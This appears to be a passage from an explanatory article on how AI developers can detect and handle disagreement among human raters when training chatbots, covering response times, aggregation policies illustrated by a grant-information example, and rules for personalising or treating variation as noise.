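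Some companies may already have the data they need to model disagreement. InstructGPT's developers, for example, split their contractors' rankings into separate pairs. A mixture model could instead treat each ranking as the work of one person, without collecting more data. However, even complete rankings do not show how strongly people prefer one response to another.

### Response times

Response times could show strength of preference without extra questions. If people decide faster when they care more, low-income students would choose the grant information quickly, while high-income students would take longer to reject it. If every user instead considered the information slightly worse, those who chose it and those who rejected it would take about the same time. One timed choice per person could therefore distinguish a population with mixed preferences from one where everyone has the same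 preference.

Halpern and colleagues cite two 2026 papers by Federico Echenique and colleagues that use response times in this way. The method requires a model of how time relates to strength of preference. Time also depends on how long the text is, how fast the person reads and whether they take a break. A developer could adjust for length and for each person's usual speed, but would then need several choices per person. A person may also decide quickly because they missed a problem, as with the false claim in a fluent answer.

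### What to do with a known disagreement

Even if a developer knew every user's utilities, someone would still have to decide how to combine them. The grant example shows this with four policies and the same utilities as before.

| Policy | Low-income students | High-income students | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never give the information | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Give it to everyone | +10 | −1 | +1.2 |
| Give it to a random 20% of users | +2 | −0.2 | +0.24 |
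| Give it only to those who want it | +10 | 0 | +2 |

A chatbot that picked a reward function from a calibrated ensemble for each conversation would give the information to a random 20%. It would represent both opinions in the right proportions, but four out of five low-income students would miss the information. Halpern and colleagues list other ways to use an ensemble, such as showing several answers, writing a statement that people with different views can accept, or choosing the reward function that best matches what a user says they want.

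Giving the information only to those who want it has the highest average, and the developer does not have to weigh one group against the other. But the chatbot has to know what each user wants, and some users may not know that the information would help them. Halpern and colleagues also report concerns that personalised chatbots could narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views. Personalisation also does not solve the problem when one user's request affects others, such as a request for help harassing a neighbour.

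Saravanan and colleagues suggest a rule for handling disagreement. If many people have no preference, the developer should ask for more information or have the system abstain. Otherwise, the developer should personalise if lasting disagreement is high and treat the variation as noise if it is low. The developer can estimate $\alpha$ and $\tau$ from the data but has to set the thresholds. A low $\tau$ may also hide a small group with a lot at stake. If 2% of people always prefer one response and the other 98% always prefer the other, $\tau$ is only 0.08, and the rule would treat the minority's preference as noise.

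When everyone must receive the same answer, a developer could try to help whichever group is worst off. If both groups start at zero, a developer following this rule would leave out the grant information, because including it would put the high-income students at −1. If the high-income students instead start at 50 and the low-income students at 20, the developer would include it, because it raises the worse-off group from 20 to 30. The developer would have to learn the starting points from something other than choices between answers, such as data on family income, and decide whether the starting points should count.
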